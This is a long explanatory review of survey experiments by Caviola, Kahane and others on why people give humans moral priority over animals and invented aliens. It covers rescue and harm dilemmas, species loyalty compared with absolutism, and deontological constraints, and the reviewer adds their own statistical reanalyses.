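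Caviola and colleagues conclude that their findings "rule out" the species-typical principle as an explanation of why people put humans first, but the evidence rules it out only as the main explanation. The principle could still explain a small part of the preference. In all four human–Atlan dilemmas, participants leaned slightly less towards the human when typical Atlans were advanced, as the principle predicts. These results are not independent, because the same people answered all four. Still, given the size of the groups, the true difference between their answers to the dilemma with two basic individuals could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to half a point.

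The researchers add that the result shows that philosophers who use the principle to defend human priority are not describing how most people reach that judgement, but does not show that the principle is mistaken as ethics. Hopster gives a reason for caution even about this conclusion, since surveys mostly record immediate reactions and people might answer differently after discussing the principle at length.

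### An impaired human or an able alien

On average, people no longer preferred the human when a human with a basic mind was compared with an advanced Atlan from an advanced species. The mean answer was 4.03, almost exactly at the midpoint (p = .86, d = 0.01). When typical Atlans were basic, the mean was 3.88, also close to the midpoint. When the comparison was with an advanced monkey, people still leaned towards the human by 1.20 points.

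The mean was 4.03, but the standard deviation was 2.04, the largest in the study, so many participants must have favoured the human and many others the Atlan. If everyone had chosen to flip a coin, the standard deviation would have been zero. The mean therefore does not imply that participants thought the two lives were equally important.

Participants also preferred an advanced Atlan to a basic Atlan and an advanced human to a basic human. As with the chimpanzees, individual capacity mattered more for nonhumans than for humans. This difference was smallest for typically advanced Atlans (d = 0.25), larger for typically basic ones (d = 0.35) and largest for monkeys (d = 0.48).

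The earlier method, applied to the two dilemmas with unequal capacities, splits the lean into a species part and a capacity part. The species part is about 0.6 points for typically advanced Atlans and 1.7 for monkeys. The capacity part is similar for both, at about 0.65 and 0.5. So capacity counted about as much as species when the nonhuman was an alien, but less than a third as much when it was a monkey. The split is rough, since it predicts a lean of only 0.6 points toward a human over an equally capable Atlan, and the actual lean was nearly one point.

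### Doubts about whether participants saw the minds as equal

Unlike the chimpanzee studies, Study 2 had no check on how participants rated the individuals' minds. The researchers checked only whether participants had understood what was typical of the species, and excluded the 55 of 614 recruits who failed this check. They acknowledge that some participants may have had mistaken ideas about the individuals they were choosing between.

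About one in seven participants in Study 1a rated the chimpanzee's mind lower than the human's, even after reading that the two were exactly the same. Any participants who thought the same of an Atlan stayed in the sample for Study 2. The instructions also described typical Atlans' mental capacities as "comparable" to those of humans, which is looser than the "exact same" of Study 1a. If some participants thought Atlans had lower mental capacities, the tendency to favour the human overstates the effect of species, perhaps considerably.

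### Helping and harming Atlans and monkeys

Participants in Study 2 treated Atlans much better than monkeys, even when typical Atlans were as simple-minded as monkeys. They preferred a basic human to a basic Atlan of this kind by 1.23 points, but to a basic monkey by 2.14 points. Mental capacity cannot explain this difference, because the two species had the same typical capacity and the two individuals had the same capacity as each other. A preference for one's own species cannot explain it either, because neither was human.

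The researchers had not expected this. Participants may have imagined Atlans as more intelligent or more humanlike than monkeys, or people may value animals less because they are animals. The researchers designed Study 4 to test these explanations and to see whether people would treat monkeys worse when helping a human required harming the nonhuman. They did not preregister this study, unlike their others.

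Study 4 had 271 American participants, of whom 249 remained after attention and comprehension checks. Each participant read about either Atlans or monkeys. In both cases, typical members had basic minds and a few had advanced ones. Participants then answered two dilemmas, one between a human and a nonhuman with basic minds and one between a human and a nonhuman with advanced minds. Because the human and nonhuman in each dilemma had equal capacities, the percentages from Study 4 directly measure preference at equal capacity, unlike those from Study 2.

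Some participants chose whom to help, as before. The others read that the only way to help the human was to actively harm the Atlan or monkey, and answered on a scale from "definitely not harm" to "definitely harm". The table reverses this scale, so a lower mean always indicates answers more favourable to the human.

| Choice | Favoured the human | Mean, both basic (SD) | Mean, both advanced (SD) | Average (SD) |
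|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help a human or an Atlan | 63.3% | 2.65 (1.56) | 2.97 (1.56) | 2.81 (1.45) |
| Help a human or a monkey | 81.8% | 2.14 (1.50) | 2.05 (1.43) | 2.09 (1.42) |
| Harm an Atlan to help a human | 35.1% | 4.23 (2.05) | 4.46 (2.10) | 4.34 (2.00) |
| Harm a monkey to help a human | 57% | 3.17 (1.97) | 3.56 (1.99) | 3.36 (1.88) |

When they could help only one individual, 63.3% of participants chose the human over the Atlan, and 81.8% chose the human over the monkey (p = .03). To help a human, 35.1% would harm an Atlan and 57% would harm a monkey (p = .02). On average, participants leaned slightly against harming the Atlan and somewhat towards harming the monkey.

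The researchers predicted that the gap between Atlans and monkeys would be wider for harm than for help, because people accept so much harm to animals in farming and research. The gap was 0.72 points for help and 0.98 for harm, about half a standard deviation in each case, and the difference between the two was not significant (p = .55). With only about 60 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

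People were less willing to harm a nonhuman for a human's sake than to help the human first. However, participants in the harm dilemmas could avoid harming anyone by doing nothing, whereas in the helping dilemmas either option meant helping one individual and not the other. The difference therefore doesn't mean that the human mattered less to them in the harm dilemmas. The researchers expect people to favour the human much more strongly if they have to harm one of the two. Other research on harm has compared such choices in more detail.

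### A possible bias against animals

To find out why monkeys did worse, the researchers asked participants to rate a typical Atlan or monkey after the dilemmas. On a scale where a typical human's mental capacities were 100, participants put an Atlan's at 43 and a monkey's at 40 on average. They also rated the two about equally similar to humans (45 and 46 out of 100). Neither difference was significant. But they considered the monkey far more of an animal, rating it 6.50 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.28 for the Atlan (d = 1.50).

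Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may have a specific bias against animals, which they call anti-animal species-absolutism. Someone with this bias gives animals less moral weight than other nonhumans with the same mental capacities, and thinks animals count for less no matter who is choosing. People could have this bias as well as a preference for humans. A monkey would then be disadvantaged both for not being human and for being an animal, while an Atlan would be disadvantaged only for not being human.

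The researchers call these results exploratory and say the evidence for this bias is clearly weaker than for the other tendencies in their paper. They mention three other possible explanations: people may feel a special obligation towards extraterrestrials, they may find a highly intelligent monkey harder to imagine than a highly intelligent alien, or some other difference between Atlans and monkeys may be responsible.

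Their data give some support to the idea that clever monkeys are hard to imagine. In the helping dilemmas, the gap between Atlans and monkeys was 0.92 points for advanced individuals but only 0.51 for basic ones, and a monkey with an ordinary monkey's mind is easy to imagine. The ratings of typical members are inconclusive because they don't show how intelligent the advanced individuals seemed to participants. But difficulty imagining clever monkeys cannot fully explain the gap, which was also significant for basic individuals and, in the harm dilemmas, was if anything larger for them (1.06 against 0.90).

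The difference in animal ratings also does not show that monkeys did worse because they are animals, since participants would call a monkey an animal whether or not this affected their choices. A more direct test would describe the same alien as an animal to some participants and not to others. And because a human made every choice in Study 4, the study cannot show that people think animals count for less regardless of who is choosing.

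Whatever the explanation, people's preference for humans over monkeys depends on more than a preference for humans. In the matched dilemmas of Study 2, participants favoured the human a little over half as strongly against typically basic Atlans as against monkeys. Part of the preference for humans over chimpanzees in Studies 1a and 1b may also depend on something about animals, or about how people imagine them. The preference of about one point for humans over typically advanced Atlans is probably a better estimate of how much being human matters by itself. This estimate would be too low if people felt a special obligation towards extraterrestrials, and too high if some participants did not really believe that the Atlan's mind was as good as the human's.

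## What changes when the rescuer is not human

In all the studies described so far, a human made the choice. People who think humans are worth more than Atlans, and people who think only that humans should look after their own kind, would both tell a human to save the human. To separate these beliefs, Caviola and colleagues asked participants in Studies 3a and 3b what a chimpanzee or an Atlan should do as the rescuer.

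Species-relativism is the view that members of every species should put their own species first. Pro-human species-absolutism is the view that humans count for more no matter who is choosing. The table shows whom each view favours when all individuals have the same mental capacities. Bredlans are another invented alien species, introduced in Study 3b.

| Rescuer | Choice | Species-relativism | Pro-human species-absolutism |
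|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human or Atlan | The human | The human |
| Atlan | Human or Atlan | The Atlan | The human |
| Atlan | Human or Bredlan | Neither | The human |
| Atlan | Atlan or Bredlan | The Atlan | Neither |
| Human | Atlan or Bredlan | Neither | Neither |

### Loyalty to family, country and species

In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams distinguishes between being important to someone and being important absolutely. He thinks it is an illusion that humans have a definite importance in the scheme of things, whatever anyone's point of view. Luther and the Renaissance writers who followed Petrarch all assumed that humans have such importance, though Luther considered humans wretchedly fallen and the Renaissance writers celebrated them as the most perfect beings in creation. Williams thinks people who put humans first need only mean that humans are "more important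 to us".

Williams also considers the possibility, familiar from science fiction, of meeting other creatures whose view of us we could respect. An Atlan rescuer is such a creature. If humans are important only to humans, an Atlan has no reason to save a human before another Atlan.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, describe two burning buildings. In the first, a rescuer can save either a permanently unconscious human or a benevolent extraterrestrial with all the capacities of a person. They think the rescuer must save the extraterrestrial because of its own characteristics. In the second, both the human and the extraterrestrial are persons, and they find it plausible that a human rescuer may save the human. The reason would be the rescuer's relationship to the human, not anything about the two individuals themselves, so an extraterrestrial rescuer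 would not have that reason.

Pugh and colleagues call this a reason of partiality, meaning a moral reason that exists only because of an attachment that someone values for its own sake. Their example is a person on a pier who has time to save either two drowning strangers or their own brother. Many people think it permissible to save the brother, even though saving two people normally takes priority over saving one. Favoring a brother or one's own child doesn't imply that they have a higher moral status than other people.

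Caviola and colleagues compare species-relativism to this kind of family loyalty and to patriotism. An American who says "America first" can accept that a French person says "France first", and neither has to think the other's compatriots are worth less. Species-absolutism is more like American exceptionalism, the belief that Americans are superior to everyone else. They also cite earlier work in which a significant number of people would save their own pet before a foreign tourist. Presumably few of those people think a pet has a higher moral status than a person.

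Whether sharing a species can justify loyalty of this kind is a separate question, and Pugh and colleagues are only tentatively in favour.

### A chimpanzee rescuer

Participants in Study 3a read about scientists comparing how fairly clever chimpanzees and cognitively impaired humans of similar ability solve problems. Both had a basic sense of right and wrong. An accident locked some of the humans and chimpanzees inside the facility, where the scientists could not reach them. Only one individual, the rescuer, could get food to them, and had to decide whether to give it to the humans or the chimpanzees. The rescuer was a human for some participants and a chimpanzee for others.

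Participants said what the rescuer should do "from an ethical perspective". They first chose one of the two groups, then answered on a seven-point scale whose midpoint meant that the two actions were equally right. The final sample was 394 Americans.

| Rescuer | Should feed its own species (forced choice) | Mean on the scale (SD) | Lean towards its own species | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 79% | 2.90 (1.59) | 1.10 | 0.69 |
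| Chimpanzee | 60% | 3.85 (1.62) | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Significantly more than half of participants said that the chimpanzee should feed the chimpanzees (p = .01), so not everyone was a species-absolutist, who would have told it to feed the humans. But the preference for the rescuer's own species differed greatly in strength between human and chimpanzee rescuers. It would have been equally strong for both if everyone were a species-relativist. The researchers had predicted both results in their preregistration, and they concluded that both views play a part.

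When asked about the chimpanzee, 60% of people favoured the chimpanzees in the forced choice, but the average answer on the scale was not significantly different from the midpoint (p = .24). The two results can differ because the forced choice had no middle option, so people who thought both actions were equally right still had to choose a side.

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much this could matter. Suppose that some people think every species should help its own, others think everyone should help humans, and the rest are impartial and choose at random when forced. Only impartial people would then say that a human should feed the chimpanzees. Since 21% said so, and half of the impartial people would have chosen the humans, about 42% would be impartial. The share who think everyone should help humans would be 19%, the difference between the 79% who said a human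 should feed the humans and the 60% who said a chimpanzee should feed the chimpanzees. That leaves 39% who think every species should help its own, so most people would not be species-relativists even though a majority told the chimpanzee to feed its own species.

One weakness of the study is that the researchers excluded 109 of the 503 people they recruited, mostly for misidentifying what they had been asked. For example, 14% thought they were judging whether a human or a chimpanzee is more moral. This left 226 people in the version with a human rescuer and 168 in the version with a chimpanzee. If the groups started out about equal, many more people must have failed the checks in the chimpanzee version, and those who remained may have differed from those in the human version. This is less worrying because the results followed the same pattern when the researchers excluded nobody.

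Some participants may also have doubted that a chimpanzee can have moral duties, even one with a basic sense of right and wrong. They might then have chosen the midpoint because they thought nothing a chimpanzee does is ethically better or worse.

### An alien rescuer

Study 3b largely avoids this problem, because every character in it has an advanced, human-level mind. Of the 214 Americans in the final sample, 104 read about a human rescuer and 110 about an Atlan rescuer. Each participant answered three dilemmas in random order: a human or an Atlan, a human or a Bredlan, and an Atlan or a Bredlan. The midpoint of the scale again meant flipping a coin.

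| Rescuer | Choice | First one | Flip a coin | Second one | Mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human or Atlan | 55.8% | 43.2% | 1.0% | 2.85 (1.25) |
| Atlan | Human or Atlan | 13.6% | 46.3% | 40.1% | 4.53 (1.58) |
| Human | Human or Bredlan | 48.1% | 50.9% | 1.0% | 3.02 (1.22) |
| Atlan | Human or Bredlan | 18.2% | 71.8% | 10.0% | 3.74 (1.22) |
| Human | Atlan or Bredlan | 2.9% | 95.2% | 1.9% | 3.98 (0.37) |
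| Atlan | Atlan or Bredlan | 45.5% | 48.2% | 6.3% | 3.24 (1.38) |

(The paper prints the last standard deviation as 0.39, but this does not fit the reported effect size of 0.55, which implies about 1.38.)

Many participants thought that rescuers should favor their own species, whether the rescuer was a human or an Atlan. When a human had to choose between saving a human and an Atlan, 55.8% said the human should save the human. When an Atlan faced the same choice, 40.1% said it should save the Atlan, and 13.6% said it should save the human. On average, answers leaned significantly towards the rescuer's own species in both cases, but more strongly when the rescuer was human (d = 0.92) than when it was an Atlan (d = 0.33).

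The answers about the Atlan rescuer are close to the rough calculation for Study 3a. In that calculation, 39% would think that every species should help its own, 19% that everyone should help humans, and 42% that neither has priority. The corresponding shares for the Atlan rescuer were 40.1%, 13.6% and 46.3%. People in the first two groups should want a human rescuer to save the human. Those groups make up 53.7% of the answers about the Atlan rescuer, close to the 55.8% who said a human rescuer should save the human.

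Flipping a coin, the egalitarian answer, was the most common single answer in every dilemma, according to the researchers. Although 55.8% of participants favoured the human over the Atlan, their answers were spread over three points of the scale. When a human had to choose between the two alien species, 95.2% said to flip a coin, compared with 71.8% when an Atlan had to choose between a human and a Bredlan.

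Of 104 participants, 58 thought humans should prioritise humans over nonhumans. The researchers describe this as "most participants", but it is not significantly more than half (p = .24), and fewer than half favoured the human over the Bredlan. As in Study 2, participants clearly favoured the human on average, but the data do not establish that a majority of people share this preference.

The coin-flippers may also include people who accept loyalty. Pugh and colleagues discuss when a rescuer is permitted to favour their own kind, but participants had to say what the rescuer should do. Someone who thinks an Atlan may save the Atlan but doesn't have to might well have chosen the midpoint. The 40.1% figure therefore probably underestimates how many people would allow an Atlan to put Atlans first.

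### Splitting the preference into two parts

The average answers in Study 3b make it possible to estimate how much of the preference for humans is loyalty and how much is extra weight for humans. The following calculation is not in the paper. Let r be the pull towards the rescuer's own species, and a the extra weight for humans whoever is choosing, both in points on the seven-point scale. When a human chooses between a human and an Atlan, both favour the human. When an Atlan makes the same choice, r favours the Atlan and a favours the human. The average leans towards the rescuer's own species were 4 − 2.85 = 1.15 and 4.53 − 4 = 0.53, so:

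r + a = 1.15

r − a = 0.53

Adding the equations gives r = 0.84, and subtracting them gives a = 0.31. Loyalty would then account for almost three-quarters of the human rescuer's preference for the human. Allowing for sampling error, r could plausibly be between about 0.65 and 1.03, and a between about 0.12 and 0.50.

Two equations with two unknowns always have an exact solution here, so these values are not yet evidence that the model is right. But the four dilemmas with Bredlans can test the model, because the calculation did not use them.

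| Rescuer | Choice | Lean towards | Model | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human or Bredlan | The human | r + a | 1.15 | 0.98 |
| Atlan | Atlan or Bredlan | The Atlan | r | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Atlan | Human or Bredlan | The human | a | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Human | Atlan or Bredlan | The Atlan | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

All four predictions are within 0.2 points of the observed answers. The test is not fully independent, because the same people answered all three dilemmas about a given rescuer and may have tried to be consistent.

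The model is based on the assumptions that the two parts simply add up, that a step on the scale means the same everywhere, and that participants expect as much loyalty from an Atlan as from a human. If they expected less from Atlans, the estimate of *a* would be too high. The dilemma between an Atlan and a Bredlan gives some reassurance, because it measures the loyalty expected from Atlans without involving a human, and the result of 0.76 is close to 0.84. The model describes averages, so the 0.31 could come from a minority who give humans much more weight.

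For Study 3a, the same method gives about 0.6 for loyalty (r) and about 0.5 for the extra weight for humans (a). But this a may also include doubts about whether chimpanzees have duties, or a bias against animals, so Study 3b is the better guide to how people value humans compared with other beings with equal mental capacities.

Caviola and colleagues use "value" for any kind of moral priority, including stronger duties to help. This can cover priority based on loyalty, which is not part of moral status in the narrower sense. If these estimated proportions are similar in Study 2, only about a quarter of the one-point lean towards humans over typically advanced Atlans reflects a belief that humans have higher moral status.

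### How strong is the evidence for absolutism?

The most direct test of pro-human species-absolutism is the Atlan's choice between a human and a Bredlan. Neither is an Atlan, so loyalty to one's own species gives the rescuer no reason to prefer either. On average, participants leaned towards the human, but the effect was small (d = 0.22, p = .03). Of the 110 participants, 20 favoured the human and 11 the Bredlan. If each of those 31 people had been equally likely to favour either one, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

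The comparison between the two rescuers is stronger evidence. Participants favoured the rescuer's own species significantly more when the rescuer was human than when the rescuer was Atlan (d = 0.44, p = .002), and the difference was larger in Study 3a (d = 0.59). Some participants therefore probably treated humans as special in a way that loyalty to one's own species cannot explain, though the researchers emphasise that only a minority did so.

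It is less clear that this minority believes humans are worth more. Every participant was human, and loyalty to other humans may have influenced what they said an Atlan should do when a human and a Bredlan were in danger. Participants also knew what humans are like and knew almost nothing about Bredlans, so the human may have seemed more real. The researchers suggest that the tendency may be mostly implicit, and that most people might reject it if someone pointed it out. The researchers cannot tell from their data, because in these dilemmas they did not ask participants directly whether humans are worth more.

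The researchers also predicted that religious people would be more inclined to absolutism, because several religions teach that humans are special. Williams cites Christian writers who argued that humans must be superior because God chose to become one. But the researchers found no significant association between people's answers to the dilemmas and either their religious affiliation, such as Catholicism, or their responses to a questionnaire about how central religion is to their lives.

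The study had only about 107 people per rescuer, so it could easily have missed a weak association. A sample of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about .27, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The association may also be weak or absent when the aliens are as clever as humans because, as the researchers point out, Catholic natural law does not necessarily hold that humans are more valuable than members of another equally rational species.

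## Harming, killing and causing pain

In most of the experiments described so far, participants chose whom to rescue. Harm came up only when Caviola and colleagues asked whether to harm an Atlan or a monkey for a human's sake. Many people think it is wrong to harm an innocent individual even when the harm would do more good than bad. Philosophers call a moral rule against such harm a deontological constraint. In the footbridge dilemma, for example, a train is about to kill five people, and the only way to save them is to push one person off a bridge. A large majority of people are reluctant to push.

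People who think humans should be saved first may also think that this rule protects humans more strongly than it protects animals. Caviola, Kahane and colleagues investigated this in ten studies with 4,662 participants, reported in *Utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people?* (2020).

### Harming a few to save many of the same kind

In Study 1, 905 Americans read about a virus that will kill 100 individuals. The only way to save them is to find a vaccine by infecting 10 healthy individuals of the same species, who will die but would otherwise have lived. Each participant read about one species and rated infecting the 10 from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right), with 4 meaning neither.

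Valuing animals less than humans does not by itself lead to different answers about whether to kill some to save more. Suppose someone thinks a pig's life is worth a hundredth of a human's. Killing 10 pigs to save 100 pigs still saves ten times as much value as it destroys, and so does killing 10 humans to save 100 humans. If only the value saved and destroyed mattered, this person would approve of both acts.

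| Species | Mean rating (SD) | Difference from humans (d) | Never right, however many it saves | Perceived suffering (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.85 (1.84) | – | 65% | 7.91 |
| Pandas | 4.33 (1.81) | 0.81 | 34% | 7.33 |
| Dogs | 4.35 (1.88) | 0.81 | 36% | 7.04 |
| Squirrels | 4.56 (1.78) | 0.94 | 39% | 7.01 |
| Chimpanzees | 4.35 (1.88) | 0.96 | 30% | 7.20 |
| Pigs | 4.85 (1.69) | 1.13 | 25% | 6.79 |

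(The mean for chimpanzees is probably a misprint, since it repeats the figure for dogs. The published effect sizes imply about 4.6.)

Participants considered the sacrifice much more wrong when it involved humans. About two-thirds said that killing ten humans could never be right, however many others it saved, while a quarter to two-fifths said the same of the animals. Among those who named a number that would justify it, the median was 100 for humans and between 45 and 50 for each animal.

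The difference also appeared in trolley dilemmas, where one individual dies to save five. Participants rated pushing a zebra off a bridge at 3.95 and pushing a human at 2.86. When the dilemma involved flipping a switch instead, the ratings rose to 5.03 for a zebra and 4.19 for a human. The gap between zebras and humans was about the same in both versions.

These results don't yet show an effect of species membership, because the animals also differed from the humans in mental capacity.

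### Animals with greater capacities than the humans

Study 8 reversed the usual difference in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees. Some of its 233 participants read about chimpanzees that could communicate, form relationships and, to a limited extent, plan ahead. The others read about severely cognitively impaired humans who were less intelligent than those chimpanzees. Participants read that the individuals could feel physical and emotional pain, then judged whether it was right to kill 10 of them to save 100.

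Participants' ratings of the chimpanzees' and humans' minds suggest that most accepted the descriptions. On average, they rated the chimpanzees' cognitive capacity at 6.01 and the humans' at 3.74, but rated their capacity for suffering almost equally (5.20 and 5.11). They still considered it more wrong to sacrifice the humans (3.47) than the chimpanzees (4.43). The effect was medium-sized (d = 0.50), about half the size of the one for chimpanzees in Study 1. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola, 2022) gives quite different figures for what appears to be the same study (103 participants and means of 3.64 and 6.72). The figures used in this paragraph are from the original paper.

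Study 10 compared beings with different capacities to suffer. One group read about happy puppies with "an extremely high capacity to experience happiness and pain". The other read about patients in a persistent vegetative state who had permanently lost the ability to feel anything. The 201 participants found the thought of harming the puppies more unpleasant (7.73 against 6.91 on a nine-point scale). Yet they judged it more wrong to kill 10 patients to save 100 (3.10, where lower scores mean more wrong) than to kill 10 puppies to save 100 (3.80; d = 0.38).

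Participants rated the patients' suffering at 3.32 on average, on a scale where 1 meant no suffering, so some did not accept that the patients felt nothing. But they thought the puppies would suffer far more (7.90), so believing that the patients could still feel something cannot explain why participants protected the patients more strongly. They may, however, have considered the patients' relatives or wishes the patients had expressed earlier in life.

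Neither study rules out the species-typical mental capacity principle, which gives impaired and unconscious humans the same status as other humans. Study 9 comes closer because it varied the capacities of a whole species, the Atlans. Some of its 625 participants read that Atlans have language, culture and long-term plans, and others read that they act on impulse and instinct. The researchers also told some participants that Atlans feel pleasure, pain and other emotions, and told others that they feel none of these.

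| Atlans | Can feel: mean (SD) | Cannot feel: mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced minds | 3.90 (1.81) | 3.95 (1.83) |
| Basic minds | 4.33 (1.74) | 4.44 (1.71) |

Participants rated sacrificing Atlans as a little under half a point more wrong when the Atlans had advanced minds. Whether Atlans could feel made no significant difference. This result surprised the researchers, who suggest the reason may be that their description covered pleasure, pain and emotion but not how conscious the Atlans were.

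Study 9 did not include humans, but it used the same vaccine dilemma and scale as Study 1, so the two can be roughly compared. Advanced Atlans that can feel scored 3.90 and humans 2.85, a gap of about one point (d of about 0.6). These Atlans and humans have similar individual and species-typical capacities, so the gap suggests that being human strengthens the rule against harm. Its size is uncertain because the scores come from separate samples and the researchers excluded 187 of the 812 people recruited for Study 9. The gap is about as large as the one-point lean towards humans in the rescue dilemmas with typically advanced Atlans.

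### How much beliefs about minds explain

Caviola and colleagues propose that people approve more of harming animals than of harming humans because they are less averse to harming animals. They suggest that this lower aversion comes partly from beliefs that animals suffer less and are less intelligent, and partly from speciesism. In all six studies in which they measured both aversion to harm and perceived suffering, people who thought the individual would suffer more were also more averse to harming it.

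Aversion nevertheless explains only a small part of the difference between humans and animals. In Study 1, participants were on average 1.04 points more averse to harming humans than animals, and each extra point of aversion went with a drop of 0.31 points in how right the sacrifice seemed. Multiplying the two gives 0.32 points, about a fifth of the total difference of roughly 1.7. In the four other studies where people were more averse to harming the humans, the same calculation gives between 7% and 30% of the difference. In the study with puppies and unconscious patients, people were more averse to harming the puppies, so aversion cannot explain the difference there.

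Beliefs about suffering could also affect the judgement other than through aversion. The regressions do not measure this because they predict aversion, not the judgement. Noisy ratings may also make the contribution of aversion look smaller than it is. The evidence on intelligence is better because the researchers varied the Atlans' intelligence experimentally. The effect was just under half a point, about a quarter of the difference between humans and animals in Study 1.

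The researchers also tested whether people protect humans more because they feel closer to them. In Study 7, participants imagined sacrificing one of their own dogs to save five of their other dogs, or one human stranger to save five strangers. They felt much closer to their own dogs (7.45 against 2.67 on a nine-point scale), but still thought it more wrong to sacrifice the stranger (3.04 against 4.22).

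### One moral theory or two

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed the idea of "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people" without fully endorsing it. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best overall outcome, so on this view people may sacrifice some animals whenever it does more good than harm, but constraints protect humans. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought it permissible to kill one chicken to save five. Shelly Kagan suspects that most people would say the same about rabbits, although he thinks that weaker constraints should protect animals too.

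Kahane and Caviola argue that ordinary people's judgements better fit a single theory, which they call Multi-level Weighted Deontology. In this theory, constraints protect every kind of being with moral status, but are weaker for those with lower status. They claim only that the theory describes the pattern of people's judgements, not that people consciously reason this way.

If people had no constraints against harming animals, they would probably have rated the vaccine sacrifice close to 7 for every animal. The means were between 4.3 and 4.9, and participants objected more to sacrificing dogs than pigs. In Study 5, the average rating was 3.28 for humans, 4.70 for animals, and 5.83 for destroying 10 paintings or chairs to save 100. The rating for objects may have been below 7 because some people have weak constraints against destroying them, or because some answers were noisy.

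People might also approve more of sacrificing animals because they care more about saving the greater number of animals than of humans. To separate this explanation from a weaker objection to harming animals, Caviola and colleagues gave 113 people two types of dilemma about either humans or pigs in Study 3. In a conflict dilemma, causing harm leads to the better outcome, as when killing one saves five. In a no-conflict dilemma, causing harm leads to the worse outcome, as when killing five saves one, but brings a selfish benefit such as money.

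Someone who cares only about outcomes rejects harm in the no-conflict dilemmas alone, while someone who objects to harm as such rejects it in both. Let U be the strength of concern for outcomes and D the strength of the objection to harm. The researchers converted ratings into probabilities of rejecting the harm (1 became 100% and 7 became 0%) and calculated:

U = P(reject, no conflict) − P(reject, conflict)

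D = P(reject, conflict) / (1 − U)

The researchers did this for each participant. Applying the formulas to the published group means gives an approximate result:

| | Humans | Pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating, conflict | 3.13 | 4.74 |
| Mean rating, no conflict | 1.66 | 2.73 |
| P(reject, conflict) | 0.645 | 0.377 |
| P(reject, no conflict) | 0.890 | 0.712 |
| U (concern for outcomes) | 0.245 | 0.335 |
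| D (objection to harm) | 0.85 | 0.57 |

Participants objected much less to harming pigs than to harming humans (d = 1.15), but their objection to harming pigs was still far from zero. Concern for outcomes was somewhat higher for pigs, but the difference was not significant (d = 0.44, p = .07), and a study of this size could easily miss a real difference. The weaker objection to harm therefore explains most of the greater willingness to sacrifice pigs, and greater concern for outcomes may explain some of it.

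Yes-or-no answers seem to fit Nozick's slogan better. In Study 4, 80.3% of 142 participants said it was right to kill 10 pigs to save 100 pigs, and 51.4% said it was right to kill 10 humans to save 100 humans. Only 4.2% said it was right to kill 10 humans to save 100 pigs. Weighted constraints can also explain these answers, because the benefit of saving 100 pigs may outweigh a weak rule against killing 10. The questions were very short, and the researchers acknowledge that some participants may have thought the ten would die anyway.

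The averages do not show that each person has weighted constraints. A mean near the midpoint could also arise if some people see nothing wrong with sacrificing animals to save a greater number and others think it is always wrong. In Study 4, 18.3% of participants said that killing 10 pigs was wrong no matter how many pigs it saved. Kahane and Caviola accept that some participants fit a more utilitarian or a more absolute view, and that further research should measure how common the weighted view is.

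Kahane and Caviola also ask whether these intuitions are good evidence about ethics. Many philosophers give common moral intuitions some authority unless they come from a discredited source. Someone could try to debunk intuitions about human priority by arguing that they reflect mere species membership and group self-interest, that neither is relevant to moral status, and that the intuitions therefore lose their authority. Kahane and Caviola consider the strong form of this argument premature, because beliefs about minds also influence the intuitions. They draw the more limited conclusion that humans may have higher moral status than animals, but that the difference would be considerably smaller without these biases. Someone who thinks, as Bernard Williams did, that people may put their own species first would reject the premise that species membership is irrelevant, at least as a reason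 for loyalty.

### Torture compared with killing

Nine of the ten studies were about killing or about destroying objects. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* (Myers, Preston and Sanborn, 2025) compared killing with torture in three studies with 472 participants in total.

Participants in the first study imagined one person who shoots random victims for fun, killing them instantly and painlessly, and another who tortures random victims for a short time and then lets them go. They rated which act was worse from 1 (torture is much worse) to 7 (killing is much worse). On average, they judged torture worse when the victims were animals (mean 3.00) and killing worse when the victims were humans (mean 4.53; d = 0.79 for the difference).

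The second study only partly replicated this. British psychology students compared torture and killing for 11 kinds of animal and 11 kinds of human, including a doctor, a baby and the participants themselves. They considered torture worse than killing for every animal and for seven of the humans, and had no significant preference for the other four. Their tendency to consider torture worse was still 0.57 points weaker for humans than for animals on a six-point scale.

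The students also rated each victim's capacity to think, which psychologists call agency, and to feel, which they call experience. Killing seemed worse relative to torture the better they thought a victim could think, and torture seemed worse the more they thought it could feel. Controlling for these ratings in a regression reduced the difference between humans and animals from 0.57 to 0.32 points, so beliefs about minds accounted for a little under half of it.

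Neither study shows whether being human makes killing worse or torture less bad, because participants rated the two acts against each other. So in the third study, some students judged only killings and others judged only torture. They compared seven potential victims in pairs: a person, an orangutan, a dog, an octopus, a cow, a pigeon and an ant. For each pair, they said which of two criminals they would stop, whose act was morally worse, who was more evil and who deserved more punishment. Myers and colleagues averaged the four answers.

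Students condemned harm to the person more than harm to the animals in both groups. The published regression coefficients imply a gap of about 1.0 points for killing and 0.8 for torture. After controlling for ratings of agency and experience, this falls to about 0.2 for killing and almost nothing for torture. (These figures assume that the coefficient for being human is an average over the two groups.)

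Myers and colleagues also compared statistical models using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another. For killing, adding whether the victim was human to a model with perceived experience made it about 50 billion times better. For torture, the model without that addition was about five times better. The researchers conclude that speciesism affects judgements about the loss of life more than judgements about suffering.

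This conclusion depends on statistical control, because nobody told the students that a person and an orangutan had the same mind or felt the same pain. Noise in the ratings could therefore exaggerate the role of species, as in the earlier regressions with the Speciesism Scale.

In the third study, controlling for experience may also have removed too much of the effect of being human. The measure of experience included sensitivity to pain, but also empathy and complex emotions such as compassion and guilt, which people associate especially with humans. Students rated the person at 4.92 out of 5 and the next highest victim, the orangutan, at 4.30. The regression can hardly separate being human from having the richest inner life, because there was only one human and nearly everyone placed that person at the top of the scale. The difference between killing and torture is more informative than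 the near-zero figure for torture, because both groups used the same measure, but the researchers emphasise that this difference was small.

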